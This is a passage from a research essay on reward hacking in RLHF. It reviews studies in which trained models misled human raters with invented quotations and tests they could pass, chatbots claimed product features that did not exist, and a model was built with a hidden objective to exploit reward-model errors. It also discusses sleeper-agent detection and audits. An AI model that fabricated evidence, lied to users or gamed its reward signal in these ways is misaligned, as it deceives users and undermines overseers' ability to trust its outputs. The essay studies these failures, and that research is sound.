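Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs, while approval rose in all of them.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | False positive rate before training | False positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
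| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the increase. Counting both wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected, evaluators made mistakes 42.9 percent of the time before the model's task-specific training and 58.5 percent afterwards, which is worse than random guessing.

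Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the run, made more errors after the model's training than before, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't trying less hard either.

In a control run, Wen and colleagues trained the same kinds of model directly on correctness. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than in the main runs. On the reading task, evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure". This suggests that the flawed training signal caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. However, the control doesn't fully isolate the effect of errors in the reward, because it also removed the pressure to be persuasive. A model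 rewarded only for choosing the right option has no reason to improve its arguments.

### What the trained models did differently

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' written reasons for their verdicts to work out what had fooled them. On the reading task, the trained model invented evidence that evaluators found more convincing, picked out passages that seemed to support the wrong option, and made false causal arguments that were harder to spot. It also argued for one option consistently, while the untrained model sometimes began by defending A and ended by defending B. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with a long invented quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

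The trained model's programs passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote, even though these tests had never appeared in training. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58.3 percent of the full set of tests but failed the first one an evaluator tried, while the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The trained model's programs also had fewer lines that might crash on unusual inputs, which evaluators tended to look for.

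Not all of these half a dozen behaviors are newly discovered exploits. The reading model already invented evidence before training, but did it badly. The programming result may need only one weakness, people's habit of testing programs on simple inputs, which the training signal was designed to copy. Some of the increase in the false positive rate could even come from real improvement. If training removes an obvious crash from a program that also has a subtle error, the program is better, but it is still wrong and its fault is now harder to find. The false positive rate would then rise even though the policy had learned no new way to mislead people.

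All of these patterns could fit the bounded hypothesis. For example, a developer might give evaluators a tool that generates difficult tests, or one that checks quotations against the passage. Wen and colleagues didn't retrain a policy against better-equipped evaluators, so we can't tell from their results whether such a fix would last.

Earlier researchers trained a "sleeper agent", a model that deliberately writes flawed code when a trigger appears in its prompt, and could detect the flawed programs almost perfectly from the model's internal activations. A similar detector did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. A detector that works on planted deception may therefore be no use against errors that arise in ordinary training.

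### A dispute about the training setup

Wen and colleagues call the effect "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", because they say it came from a standard training procedure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute this. They had planned to build on the experiment but found serious problems in its code.

On the reading task, the reward models were given the question, the two options and an argument, but not the story, so they could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it against the text. The policy was given the story, but the code cut it off after about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened texts, and it classified 86 to 89 percent of examples as lacking enough information to answer the question, so the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer. When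 they re-ran the original training, the policy gave the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

They then repeated the run that used the general reward model, this time giving both networks the full story. The longer texts required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which they also had reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original run it had stayed near 50. When they again left out or shortened the stories but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance. Even then they saw no reward hacking, which they defined as a rising proxy reward with falling accuracy.

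Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software often shortens its inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have the same problem. They said they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. This is partly fair, since nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. But their evaluators could at least look up a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. The paper mentioned neither limitation, and a reader would reasonably have assumed that the policy had been given the text it was asked about.

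I̲t matters which claim the criticism damages.

People in the original study did accept more wrong answers after the model was trained. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the experiment, but their work undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF would have the same effect. When a policy can earn reward by being right, training gives it less incentive to bluff. Chandna and colleagues' definition of reward hacking also misses a policy whose arguments become more convincing while its accuracy stays at chance.

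By rough arithmetic, the missing human study could have found that training left users slightly better off overall, even though each wrong answer became much harder to catch. If the repaired policy's wrong answers were as convincing as those in the original study, their false positive rate would be 70.2 percent. Only 28 percent of the policy's answers are wrong, so people would be misled about 20 percent of the time. Before training, 51 percent of answers were wrong and the false positive rate was 46.7 percent, so people would have been misled about 24 percent of the time.

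The programming result is more credible. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the 384-token limit on each program may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They also accept that, in general, optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in practice.

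### What a full curve would cost

Even without these problems, the study has only one measurement before training and one after. It can show that exploitation increased, but not whether the increase would level off or continue with more training. Stiennon and colleagues measured human approval at several optimization strengths, but had no known answers to compare it with. Testing the two hypotheses requires both known answers and measurements at several optimization strengths.

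The main obstacle is the number of judgments. To compare false positive rates p₁ and p₂ at two checkpoints (saved versions of the policy from different stages of training), the number of wrong answers needed at each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constants correspond to a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For a 5-point change near 50 percent, n is about 1,570. Rating that many answers at three minutes each would take about 78 rater-hours per checkpoint, compared with 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' whole study. They measured false positive rates on roughly 100 wrong answers per model, enough to detect a change of about 20 points. That was adequate for the large effects they found, but it would be too few to show most of the detail in a curve.

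The evaluation would actually take longer, because evaluators would also need to see right answers. If they saw only wrong ones, they would soon learn to reject everything. If half the answers are right, each checkpoint takes about 157 hours. If the policy improves to 72 percent accuracy, finding 1,570 wrong answers takes about 5,600 judgments, or 280 hours. Showing the same questions at every checkpoint would somewhat reduce the number of judgments needed, while similarities among one person's verdicts would increase it.

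Showing that a curve levels off is harder still, because the experimenter has to compare two successive increases and the middle checkpoint's sampling error affects both. Detecting a 5-point difference between the increases takes about three times as many wrong answers, or 4,700 per checkpoint.

A large AI company could easily afford these tests. Wen and colleagues paid between $1.50 and $3 for each reading judgment. At those rates, the simpler comparison would cost roughly $47,000 to $94,000 for ten checkpoints with half the answers wrong. That is a lot for a university group but very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Like the curves from simulated raters, the simpler comparison would not show how many exploits were responsible.

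### Persuasion experiments

Research on political persuasion has been done at the scale this kind of test requires. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The experiments measured how far a conversation moved people's opinions and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. Training models for persuasion made them up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing the prompt made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also tended to reduce accuracy.

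This resembles what Wen and colleagues found, with a much larger sample, but a rater is supposed to look for faults and can reject an answer, whereas someone discussing a political issue has no such job. People can also change their minds for good reasons, and many political questions have no correct answer to check against, so there is no equivalent of a false positive rate. The comparisons are also across different models and methods, rather than following one policy as it is optimized more strongly. They make it more plausible that pressure to convince people makes models less accurate, but they don't show whether a model would eventually run out of rater weaknesses to exploit.

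### Whether rushed raters exaggerate the problem

One could reasonably object that Wen and colleagues mostly measured the effect of hurry, since three minutes is very little time to check an argument about a long passage. They set a single time limit for each task and did not test more or less capable evaluators, so we don't know how much of the increase would remain with an hour per question. If most of it disappeared, paying for more careful rating would be an effective fix.

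However, more time helps only if the rater has access to the relevant information. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a case where the rater doesn't. A customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask a chatbot which products have it because only the chatbot can see the specifications. A customer who rates the conversation immediately is rating how good they expect the purchase to be, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by lying.

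Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on either immediate or delayed feedback from a simulated customer, played by a language model with 70 billion parameters. They scored the real value of a purchase as −1 if it lacked the required feature, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and otherwise as the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while real value fell, eventually below zero. When the customer gave feedback after learning how the purchase had turned out, satisfaction and real value rose together.

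They then had 200 people use the trained chatbots.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on delayed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. Hurry can't fully explain errors like these, because the customers lacked a fact they couldn't have learned by rereading. But people rated only the two finished chatbots. The rise in satisfaction and fall in value during training came from simulated customers.

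*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, examined what the chatbot trained on immediate feedback had learned. Before training, the chatbot claimed that a product had the desired feature in 11.8 percent of cases where the information it was given showed that the product lacked it, and in 20.9 percent of cases where the specifications left the matter open. After training, the figures were 67.9 and 84.5 percent. Its internal estimates of what was true changed much less than its claims. As with the invented evidence in Wen and colleagues' reading task, training made one existing exploit far more common rather than leading the model to discover many.

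Delayed feedback addresses the cause of the problem, since the chatbot can't change a product's specifications by describing them well. But in the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products. If training works the same way, a chatbot could still talk customers out of good purchases without any penalty. Liang and colleagues don't report this happening, but they tested the fix in only one round of training, which isn't enough to see whether new exploits replace old ones.

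### Helping the rater with a critic

Debate is another approach to the rater's limits, in which one model gives an answer, another argues that it is wrong, and the rater decides after reading both. Experiments with human judges have had mixed results, which *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes. Early debates about QuALITY passages didn't significantly improve people's accuracy. Later ones helped when skilled people debated but not when GPT-4 did, and another study found a benefit when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

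Kenton and colleagues tested the use of debate in training, with a weaker model replacing human raters as the judge. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on mathematics problems and used the correct answers only for evaluation. Without debate, the judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate as the policy learned to exploit it, and the policy's own accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without debate and 77.3 percent for a policy trained directly on correct answers.

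The policy exploited weaker judges sooner, which gives some support to the objection about rushed raters. An extra round of debate made up for the weaker judge. But the critic could also exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge unless developers restrict the players.

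This is a small example of the pattern the adaptive hypothesis predicts, in which closing one route to unearned approval opens another. The word limit was also a successful repair, at least for as long as training continued. Because the experiment used a judge model, we can't know whether a person would have noticed the padding sooner or given up reading the critiques.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

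All of these comparisons depend on a trustworthy gold evaluation. One is easy to get from mathematics problems and product specifications, but developers rely on human feedback mostly for tasks where one is hard to get. For those tasks, the usual substitute is a panel of experts.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari et al., 2026) tested such a panel in mental health. Three certified psychiatrists independently rated language models' responses using the same instructions and a calibrated rubric. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. This coefficient is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the responses, so at least 70 percent of the variation came from other sources. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses concerning suicide and self-harm, where reliable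 evaluation matters most.

If the disagreement were random error, a larger panel would solve the problem. If those coefficients are treated as the reliability of a single rater, a standard formula implies that reaching a reliability of 0.8 would require averaging the ratings of about 10 psychiatrists on the best items and about 42 on the worst. But Jafari argues that the disagreement is real and that averaging hides it. In *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing*, Myers reports Jafari's advice to model the experts' different frameworks separately and to treat disagreement as a reason for closer human attention. If two psychiatrists disagree about what a good response should do, their average rating may describe a response that neither would endorse.

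In an experiment on exploitation, random mistakes in the gold labels mostly make the effect look smaller. Suppose 30 percent of the answers that experts mark as wrong are actually right, and that training doesn't change how often raters approve right answers. A true increase of 24 points in the false positive rate would then appear as an increase of about 17. Mistakes that the experts share with the raters are worse because they can hide an exploit completely, as they could have in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment. And if experts follow different frameworks, a policy could satisfy one group while doing worse by another's standards, and whether that counts as an exploit would depend on which experts the experimenter hired.

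Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. On some trials, the page showed them the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91 percent of these swaps, and many justified a choice they hadn't made. This weakens the case for asking raters for reasons and trusting the ratings that come with good ones. It doesn't show that their original choices were wrong, and real rating systems don't secretly swap answers.

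Wu also trained reward models on preference data with some of the labels deliberately reversed. When half were reversed, the labels contained no information about quality, but the reward model still tended to score longer answers higher. Selecting the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers steadily raised the score but brought no improvement on the gold measure, here another reward model trained on the original labels. A policy can therefore get higher scores by writing longer answers even if raters don't share a bias toward length, because a reward model can favor length when their judgments contain too little information.

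## Counting the exploits a model finds during one training run

Counting the exploits a policy uses takes a dated list of what goes wrong in its answers during training, because a falling gold score doesn't show how many there are. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) published such a list for two tasks in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They compiled it for their method, Dynalize, which uses a language model to spot faults that the reward model seems to reward and penalizes them while training continues.

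In one task, a policy wrote the next reply in a counseling conversation, and the reward model came from the preferences of clinical psychologists. In the other, a policy wrote short stories, and the reward model came from people's preferences between stories. Each policy started from a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and trained for 200 steps. At every step it wrote 512 answers, 16 for each of 32 prompts.

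### Training on the reward model alone

Baldo and colleagues first trained policies without penalties. They used MindEval as the gold evaluation for counseling and EQ-Bench Creative Writing as the one for stories. In MindEval, one language model plays the patient and another rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. In EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a judge model scores 96 stories, and the result ranges from 0 to 100.

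| Task and training signal | Best checkpoint | Average over steps 150–200 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| Counseling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the benchmark score rose and then fell in both tasks while the reward model's score kept climbing. About half of the fall in counseling came from one criterion, which covers whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and formulaic structure. Scores for clinical accuracy and ethical conduct declined much less.

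By the end of training, the policies had become repetitive. About 60 percent of counseling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In one conversation, a person told the counselor that their irritation "kinda took over". The policy answered with a long recap, a reminder about a family brunch and a bulleted list of three things to try, while the policy trained with penalties asked what the moment had looked like.

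Starting one reply with "Okay" does no harm, and a rater who sees one reply at a time can't know that most of the others start the same way, however carefully they read it. Baldo and colleagues also tried letting the policy write up to four replies in the same conversation, so that the reward model could see the earlier ones. The benchmark score still rose and then fell.

GLM 5.2, a large language model, played the patients, rated the conversations and wrote the penalties. No psychologist or reader graded any of the policies. The policy trained with penalties had an advantage because it had learned to avoid what GLM 5.2 penalized. The decline without penalties doesn't have this problem, since GLM 5.2 played no part in training that policy. Two other judge models rated the same conversations, and their ratings showed the same decline and also favored the policy trained with penalties.

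### The discovery curves

Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 answers from the latest batch, two for each of 16 prompts. It looks for faults in answers that the reward model scored above average for their prompt, because training makes those answers more common. If it finds the same fault in answers to at least two prompts, it can propose a penalty, with a description specific enough to check against a single answer. A second pass rejects the proposal if an existing penalty covers it. At most one penalty is added to the list each time.

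A smaller judge model checks every training answer against the list, and the reward becomes

reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model predicts that raters will prefer an answer that scores half a point higher than another 62 percent of the time. An exploit that adds more than half a point to an answer's score still raises the score after one penalty. Dynalize drops a penalty from the list once no sampled answer triggers it.

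The published log shows the step at which each penalty was added to the list. Counting the penalties added in each block of 50 steps gives a discovery curve for each task, and merging similar penalties before counting gives alternative curves.

| Task and grouping | Steps 1–50 | 51–100 | 101–150 | 151–200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling, as logged | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 20 |
| Counseling, near-duplicates merged | 6 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 13 |
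| Counseling, all padding counted as one | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Stories, as logged | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Stories, near-duplicates merged | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

As logged, the counseling curve keeps climbing, which favors adaptive exploitation. The story curve flattens, with eleven new penalties in the first half and four in the second, which favors bounded exploitation. But these counts are small, and if new penalties arrived at a constant rate, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

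The counseling result also depends on what counts as a new exploit. Five of the 20 penalties, added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, are for unrequested explanations, such as how a breathing exercise affects the nervous system. Two others are for restating what the person just said, two for hedging, and two for unrequested reassurance. If each of these groups counts as one exploit, the 20 penalties cover only 13. By that count, none of the three penalties from steps 101 to 150 is for a new exploit, and only three of the last six are.

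Twelve of the 20 descriptions mention length, and several more describe padding in other words. If all padding counts as one exploit, only about five kinds remain, and four of those five appeared in the first 100 steps. Besides padding, the kinds are telling people what they have realized before they say so, commenting on the conversation itself, turning to the future when the person is talking about the present, and putting dashes in every sentence.

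Which grouping is most useful depends on what a developer wants to learn. A developer who writes narrow penalties needs the long list, because each entry required its own penalty. The penalty at step 25 covered explanations attached to an exercise, and the one at step 102 covered explanations of why a symptom matters, so a policy could avoid the first by moving its explanation elsewhere. A developer who wants to know how many weaknesses the reward model has would find the shorter lists more useful, since a single tendency to reward explanation could account for all five entries. Anyone who groups the entries after seeing when they appeared can make the curve bend either way. A proper test would fix the grouping rule in advance and have several people apply it without knowing when each entry appeared.

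### How the logging procedure shapes the curve

The cap of one penalty every five steps allows at most 40 entries. If GLM 5.2 notices three faults at once, two have to be logged later, so the cap can spread an early burst of discoveries evenly over later steps. It probably isn't the main reason the counseling curve looks straight, because the log contains only 20 of the 40 possible entries, and only six of the first ten.

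Sampling matters more, because GLM 5.2 reads only 32 of every 2,560 answers the policy writes and will often miss a rare fault. If a fault occurs independently in 5 percent of answers and GLM 5.2 always recognizes it, the chance of seeing it under two different prompts in one sample of 32 is about 47 percent. For a fault in 1 percent of answers, the chance is about 4 percent. The date in the log is therefore closer to when an exploit became common than to when it first appeared.

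Some of the exploits probably predate this training. The counseling policy trained without penalties ended with more than four of the listed faults per reply, nearly three times as many as at the start, so the starting policy must have averaged around one and a half. The first penalty was added to the list at step 5, when training had hardly begun. At least some of the early rise in the curve comes from GLM 5.2 detecting faults the policy had before training.

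The duplicate filter could distort the curve in either direction. It is instructed to treat a proposal as already covered when in doubt, so as the list grows, it may reject faults that are new and flatten the curve too early. But it compares proposals only with active penalties. If a penalty works and is removed from the list, the same fault can return under another name and be counted as a discovery. This may have happened late in the counseling run, where penalties for unrequested explanation and for reassurance each appeared twice within 15 steps. In story writing, a penalty for excessive length joined the list at step 25 and again at step 45.

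The log also leaves out patterns visible only across many answers. A penalty has to be checkable against a single answer, so the habit of putting "galactic" in every story couldn't be logged, even though it was among the most obvious changes in the policy trained without penalties. The nearest entry is about stories that raise the stakes to a cosmic scale.

The biggest complication is that the penalties can change which exploits the model finds. Deducting half a point for an exploit pushes training toward other patterns, so a run with penalties could turn up exploits that an ordinary run would never reach. This partly serves to test the adaptive hypothesis, which predicts that new exploits will replace repaired ones, but it means the curve no longer shows the effect of optimization strength alone. The obvious control is to have GLM 5.2 keep its list without applying the penalties, but Baldo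 and colleagues don't report one. They did show that the penalties didn't create all of these exploits. When they checked the final replies of the counseling policy trained without penalties against the whole list, more than 90 percent had at least one of the faults.

The log also relies on GLM 5.2 alone to identify faults, and nobody tested the 35 faults individually to confirm that they are exploits. Some may be harmless or even useful. For example, restating what a client has said is a standard counseling technique, and the psychologists may have had good reasons for preferring it. A few of the story faults, such as garbled text mid-sentence, look more like a model breaking down than something readers had ever rewarded.

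### Retraining the reward model on the exploits

Even with penalties, the reward model still gives high scores to the same faults. Baldo and colleagues therefore tried to correct the reward model itself, using the logged exploits. From the counseling run they built about 15,000 pairs of replies to the same prompt. The preferred reply triggered no penalties and had a reward-model score in the top quarter, and the other triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model.

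The new reward model predicted held-out preferences about as well as the old one, with 78.61 percent accuracy against 78.48. A policy trained on it still overoptimized. Its benchmark score rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Evaluations of simulated raters retrained over several rounds tracked only scores, so they couldn't show whether the exploits had changed. Dynalize also logs penalties, and Baldo and colleagues describe the 15 it logged with the new reward model as mostly different from the first 20.

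The descriptions don't support this very well. Ten of the 15 have a fairly close counterpart on the first list.

| Fault under the original reward model | Matching faults under the retrained one |
|---|---|
| Several questions in one reply | Two entries, one with an identical title |
| Restating the person's words before a question | Two entries |
| Unrequested explanation | One entry |
| Offering a menu of options | One entry |
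| Telling people what their experience means | Two entries |
| Over-detailed instructions | One entry |
| Elaborate hypotheticals | One entry |
| No counterpart | Five entries: very short replies, empty sign-offs, praise for an insight as "useful", asking about an exercise before the person has done it, and abstract questions |

(The matches in the last two rows before the unmatched entries are looser than the others, and a strict reader might reject them.)

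On this reading, the repair failed mainly because it didn't remove the exploits it was aimed at. That counts against the bounded hypothesis, which predicts that repairs last, but the adaptive hypothesis doesn't predict this pattern either. The policy may have kept asking three questions at once because this still earned reward. Or GLM 5.2 may have been prone to report this behavior because its instructions give "stacking multiple questions" as a typical example of what to look for. If so, it would tend to list the behavior whatever the reward model had learned.

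Very short replies are the best evidence of adaptation. Most of the original exploits made replies longer, and the corrective pairs trained the new reward model to score replies without those exploits higher. The second penalty logged in the new run was for replies of a single word or fragment, such as "Night." The correction seems to have gone too far and made the new reward model exploitable by replies that are too short.

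The team may also have weakened the repair by choosing the preferred reply in each pair partly for its high score from the original reward model. If that model also overvalued something not on the list, such as praise, the preferred replies would tend to contain more of it, and the new model would learn to overvalue it too. New judgments from psychologists could have avoided this, but the repair used none. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people who had learned about these faults would stop rewarding them.

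There was also only one repair, so there are only two measurements to compare, too few to establish a trend. The drop from 20 penalties to 15 could easily be due to chance. Experiments that attack and repair the same system over many rounds can better show whether exploits become harder to find.

### Estimating how many exploits remain unseen

A list of exploits leaves out the ones that nobody has noticed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many insect species their traps missed, and two of their estimators can be applied to exploits.

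The older one comes from wartime code breaking. I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. Suppose that people read a random sample of a policy's answers and record every exploit they see. Let n be the number of sightings, S the number of different kinds, f₁ the number of kinds they saw exactly once and f₂ the number they saw exactly twice. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, give the two formulas as

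Good-Turing: chance that the next sighting is a new kind ≈ f₁/n

Chao1: total number of kinds ≈ S + f₁²/(2f₂)

If readers record 200 sightings of 20 kinds of exploit, with 8 kinds seen once and 4 seen twice, the chance that the next sighting is of a new kind is about 8/200, or 4 percent. The estimated total is 20 + 64/8, or 28 kinds, so about eight remain unseen.

Both formulas rely on the rare kinds of exploit. If many kinds turned up only once, the readers probably missed others like them, since they could easily have missed these too. A kind that turned up fifty times was always unlikely to escape notice, so it doesn't help estimate what the readers missed.

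The Chao1 formula follows from assuming that the number of times each rare kind turns up in a sample of this size has a Poisson distribution with the same mean, λ. The number of kinds seen once, divided by the number never seen, should then be about λ. The number seen twice, divided by the number seen once, should be about λ/2. In the example the second ratio is 4/8, so λ is 1, and the number never seen should be about the same as the number seen once, which is eight. Some kinds are usually much rarer than others, which makes the true total higher than the estimate, so Chao1 is best understood as a lower bound.

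Software testers already use these methods. In fuzzing, a program generates huge numbers of inputs to find ones that make another program fail, and testers want to know how much risk remains when they stop. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes measuring this risk with the Good-Turing figure, which it calls the discovery probability. The analogy with exploits is good but has an important gap, because a policy keeps changing during training and a program under test does not. Further training may make a very rare exploit common. For example, replies beginning with "Okay" went from almost none to 60 percent. So a 4 percent chance of seeing something new is a poor guide to how bad the unseen exploits could become.

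Baldo and colleagues' log lacks the numbers needed for either formula. It records when each exploit was added to the list but omits repeat sightings, so we can't tell which kinds appeared once or twice. An experimenter would need to freeze the policy at a checkpoint, draw answers at random, and record every exploit in each answer, including those already on the list.

### Using the estimates to detect adaptation

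Both estimators assume random sampling from a fixed, finite set of kinds of exploit. The bounded and adaptive hypotheses differ on whether that set is fixed, so the estimates can help test them. If exploitation is bounded, estimates from successive checkpoints should settle around the same total. If the estimated total keeps rising as optimization strength grows, the set probably isn't fixed, which is evidence of adaptive exploitation.

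The checkpoints need equal numbers of sightings, because Chao1 tends to underestimate more in small samples, so its estimate would rise with sample size alone. Only a sustained rise is evidence that the set of exploits is growing. The estimate can also rise for a while with a fixed set, as training makes rare exploits common enough for readers to notice, but that rise has to stop eventually.

A flat estimate can also mislead, because a policy that drops one exploit each time it picks up another would always have about the same number while still finding new ones. The experimenter therefore has to compare the lists of exploits as well as the totals, and count how many exploits at each checkpoint had never appeared before.

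The estimates can also be tested against new sightings. The next 100 in the example should include about three new kinds, according to a formula that Schmitz and Rahmann give for extending a sample. If the next 100 come from a more strongly optimized policy and include ten new kinds, either the set has grown or the first estimate was far too low. A second sample from the original checkpoint would help to decide which. If it includes about three new kinds, the estimate was sound and training enlarged the set.

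Pooling sightings from a whole training run breaks the assumption of random sampling, though it would be simpler. *STADS* (2018), which applied these estimators to fuzzing, discusses the bias that arises when a search changes its strategy as it goes. In its experiments, the bias was large at first and shrank as discoveries slowed. Penalties could cause a more persistent bias. A penalty suppresses an exploit soon after its discovery, so the exploit may be seen only once or twice in the whole run. A large number of such exploits raises the estimate of how many remain unseen, making it too high.

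Splitting one exploit into several has the same effect, which can be large. Suppose four of the eight kinds seen once were rewordings of common exploits, as some of the counseling penalties seem to be. Merging them with those exploits cuts the list from 20 kinds to 16, with four seen once and four seen twice. The Good-Turing figure falls from 4 percent to 2 percent, and the Chao1 estimate falls from 28 kinds to 18.

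Biologists who identify species from DNA have the same problem, because a sequencing error can look like a new species with a single member. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* proposes estimating the true number of kinds seen once from the counts of kinds seen more often, which are less likely to be errors. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* uses this method in a study of insect diversity. The method might work for exploits too, but only if accidental splits mostly produce kinds seen once. It won't correct the count if readers consistently split one exploit into two common ones.

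### A model known to be adaptive

A test for adaptive exploitation is easier to trust if it gives the right answer on a model known to be adaptive. In 2025, Anthropic researchers Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a suitable model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave it a known flaw so that teams could practice finding it.

The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 520,000 invented documents describing a fictional Oxford study. According to the documents, reward models make 52 specific errors, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate and Python code that breaks the language's naming conventions. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors, first by imitating examples and then by reinforcement learning. They excluded the other five from this stage by removing any example where one could apply.

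The model learned to exploit those five as well. Marks and colleagues measured how often it did so when it had the opportunity.

| Stage of training | 47 trained errors | 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After reading the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitating examples | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original model's rates aren't zero because any model will sometimes put chocolate in a recipe. Two other ways of choosing the five held-out errors gave similar results.

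A second experiment introduced errors that appeared nowhere in training. The prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favor, for example, unnecessary blocks of code. The model then had to answer a question about a different article, and it sometimes put its answer in a block of code. To rule out general suggestibility, the researchers also tried articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. The model adapted at run time, following the supposed preferences of reward models more often than those of other groups, and the difference grew over the course of training.

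Any valid test for adaptive exploitation should flag this model, at least if the test claims to cover run-time adaptation. Counting exploits in ordinary conversations probably wouldn't flag it. Unless the model is told about further errors, it can exploit only the 52 it already knows about, so a discovery curve from the finished model would level off near that number. Counting the kinds of exploit that appear across training might not work either, because the original model already produced many of the patterns occasionally. Training changed how often they appeared and how the model responds when told about another error.

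A weak search can also make the count too low. Marks and colleagues had four teams audit the model without telling them its flaw. Three had access to the training data and identified the flaw by finding the invented documents. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and after more than 70 hours of combined work it had found less than 15 percent of the 52 exploits. The model had been trained to conceal its objective, which made the task harder than it might be with an ordinary policy. Still, if that team's discovery curve had flattened, an estimate based on it would have been far too low.

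The test that does flag the model is an intervention in which researchers describe a weakness that training has never rewarded and check whether the model's answers change to exploit it. Marks and colleagues also provide something close to a negative control. They trained a second model without the invented documents but kept the rest of the training, and it showed substantially less of this behavior. A good test should therefore give a much stronger result for the main model than for the second one.

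The model has three limitations as a control for experiments on human raters. The errors were fictional and belonged to reward models, and a program and a judge model assigned the reward during reinforcement learning, so there was no human rater to exploit. The model also read explicit descriptions of every weakness, whereas a model facing real people would usually have to infer what they miss. Finally, because the model adapts at run time, it can't be used to check whether a test would detect adaptation during training. That would require a different control, such as a reward model with planted errors, some of which increase the reward only after developers have fixed the others.

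## Predicting which flaw in a judge a model finds first

A policy that keeps finding new exploits may be adapting, or it may be working through a fixed list of exploits, some of which take longer to find by chance. To tell these apart, we need to know what order and pace a fixed list would produce. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested a way to predict the order before training starts. All the graders were judge models, so the results apply to people only by analogy.

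### Exposure

Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge model rewards it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates to get a pattern's exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR

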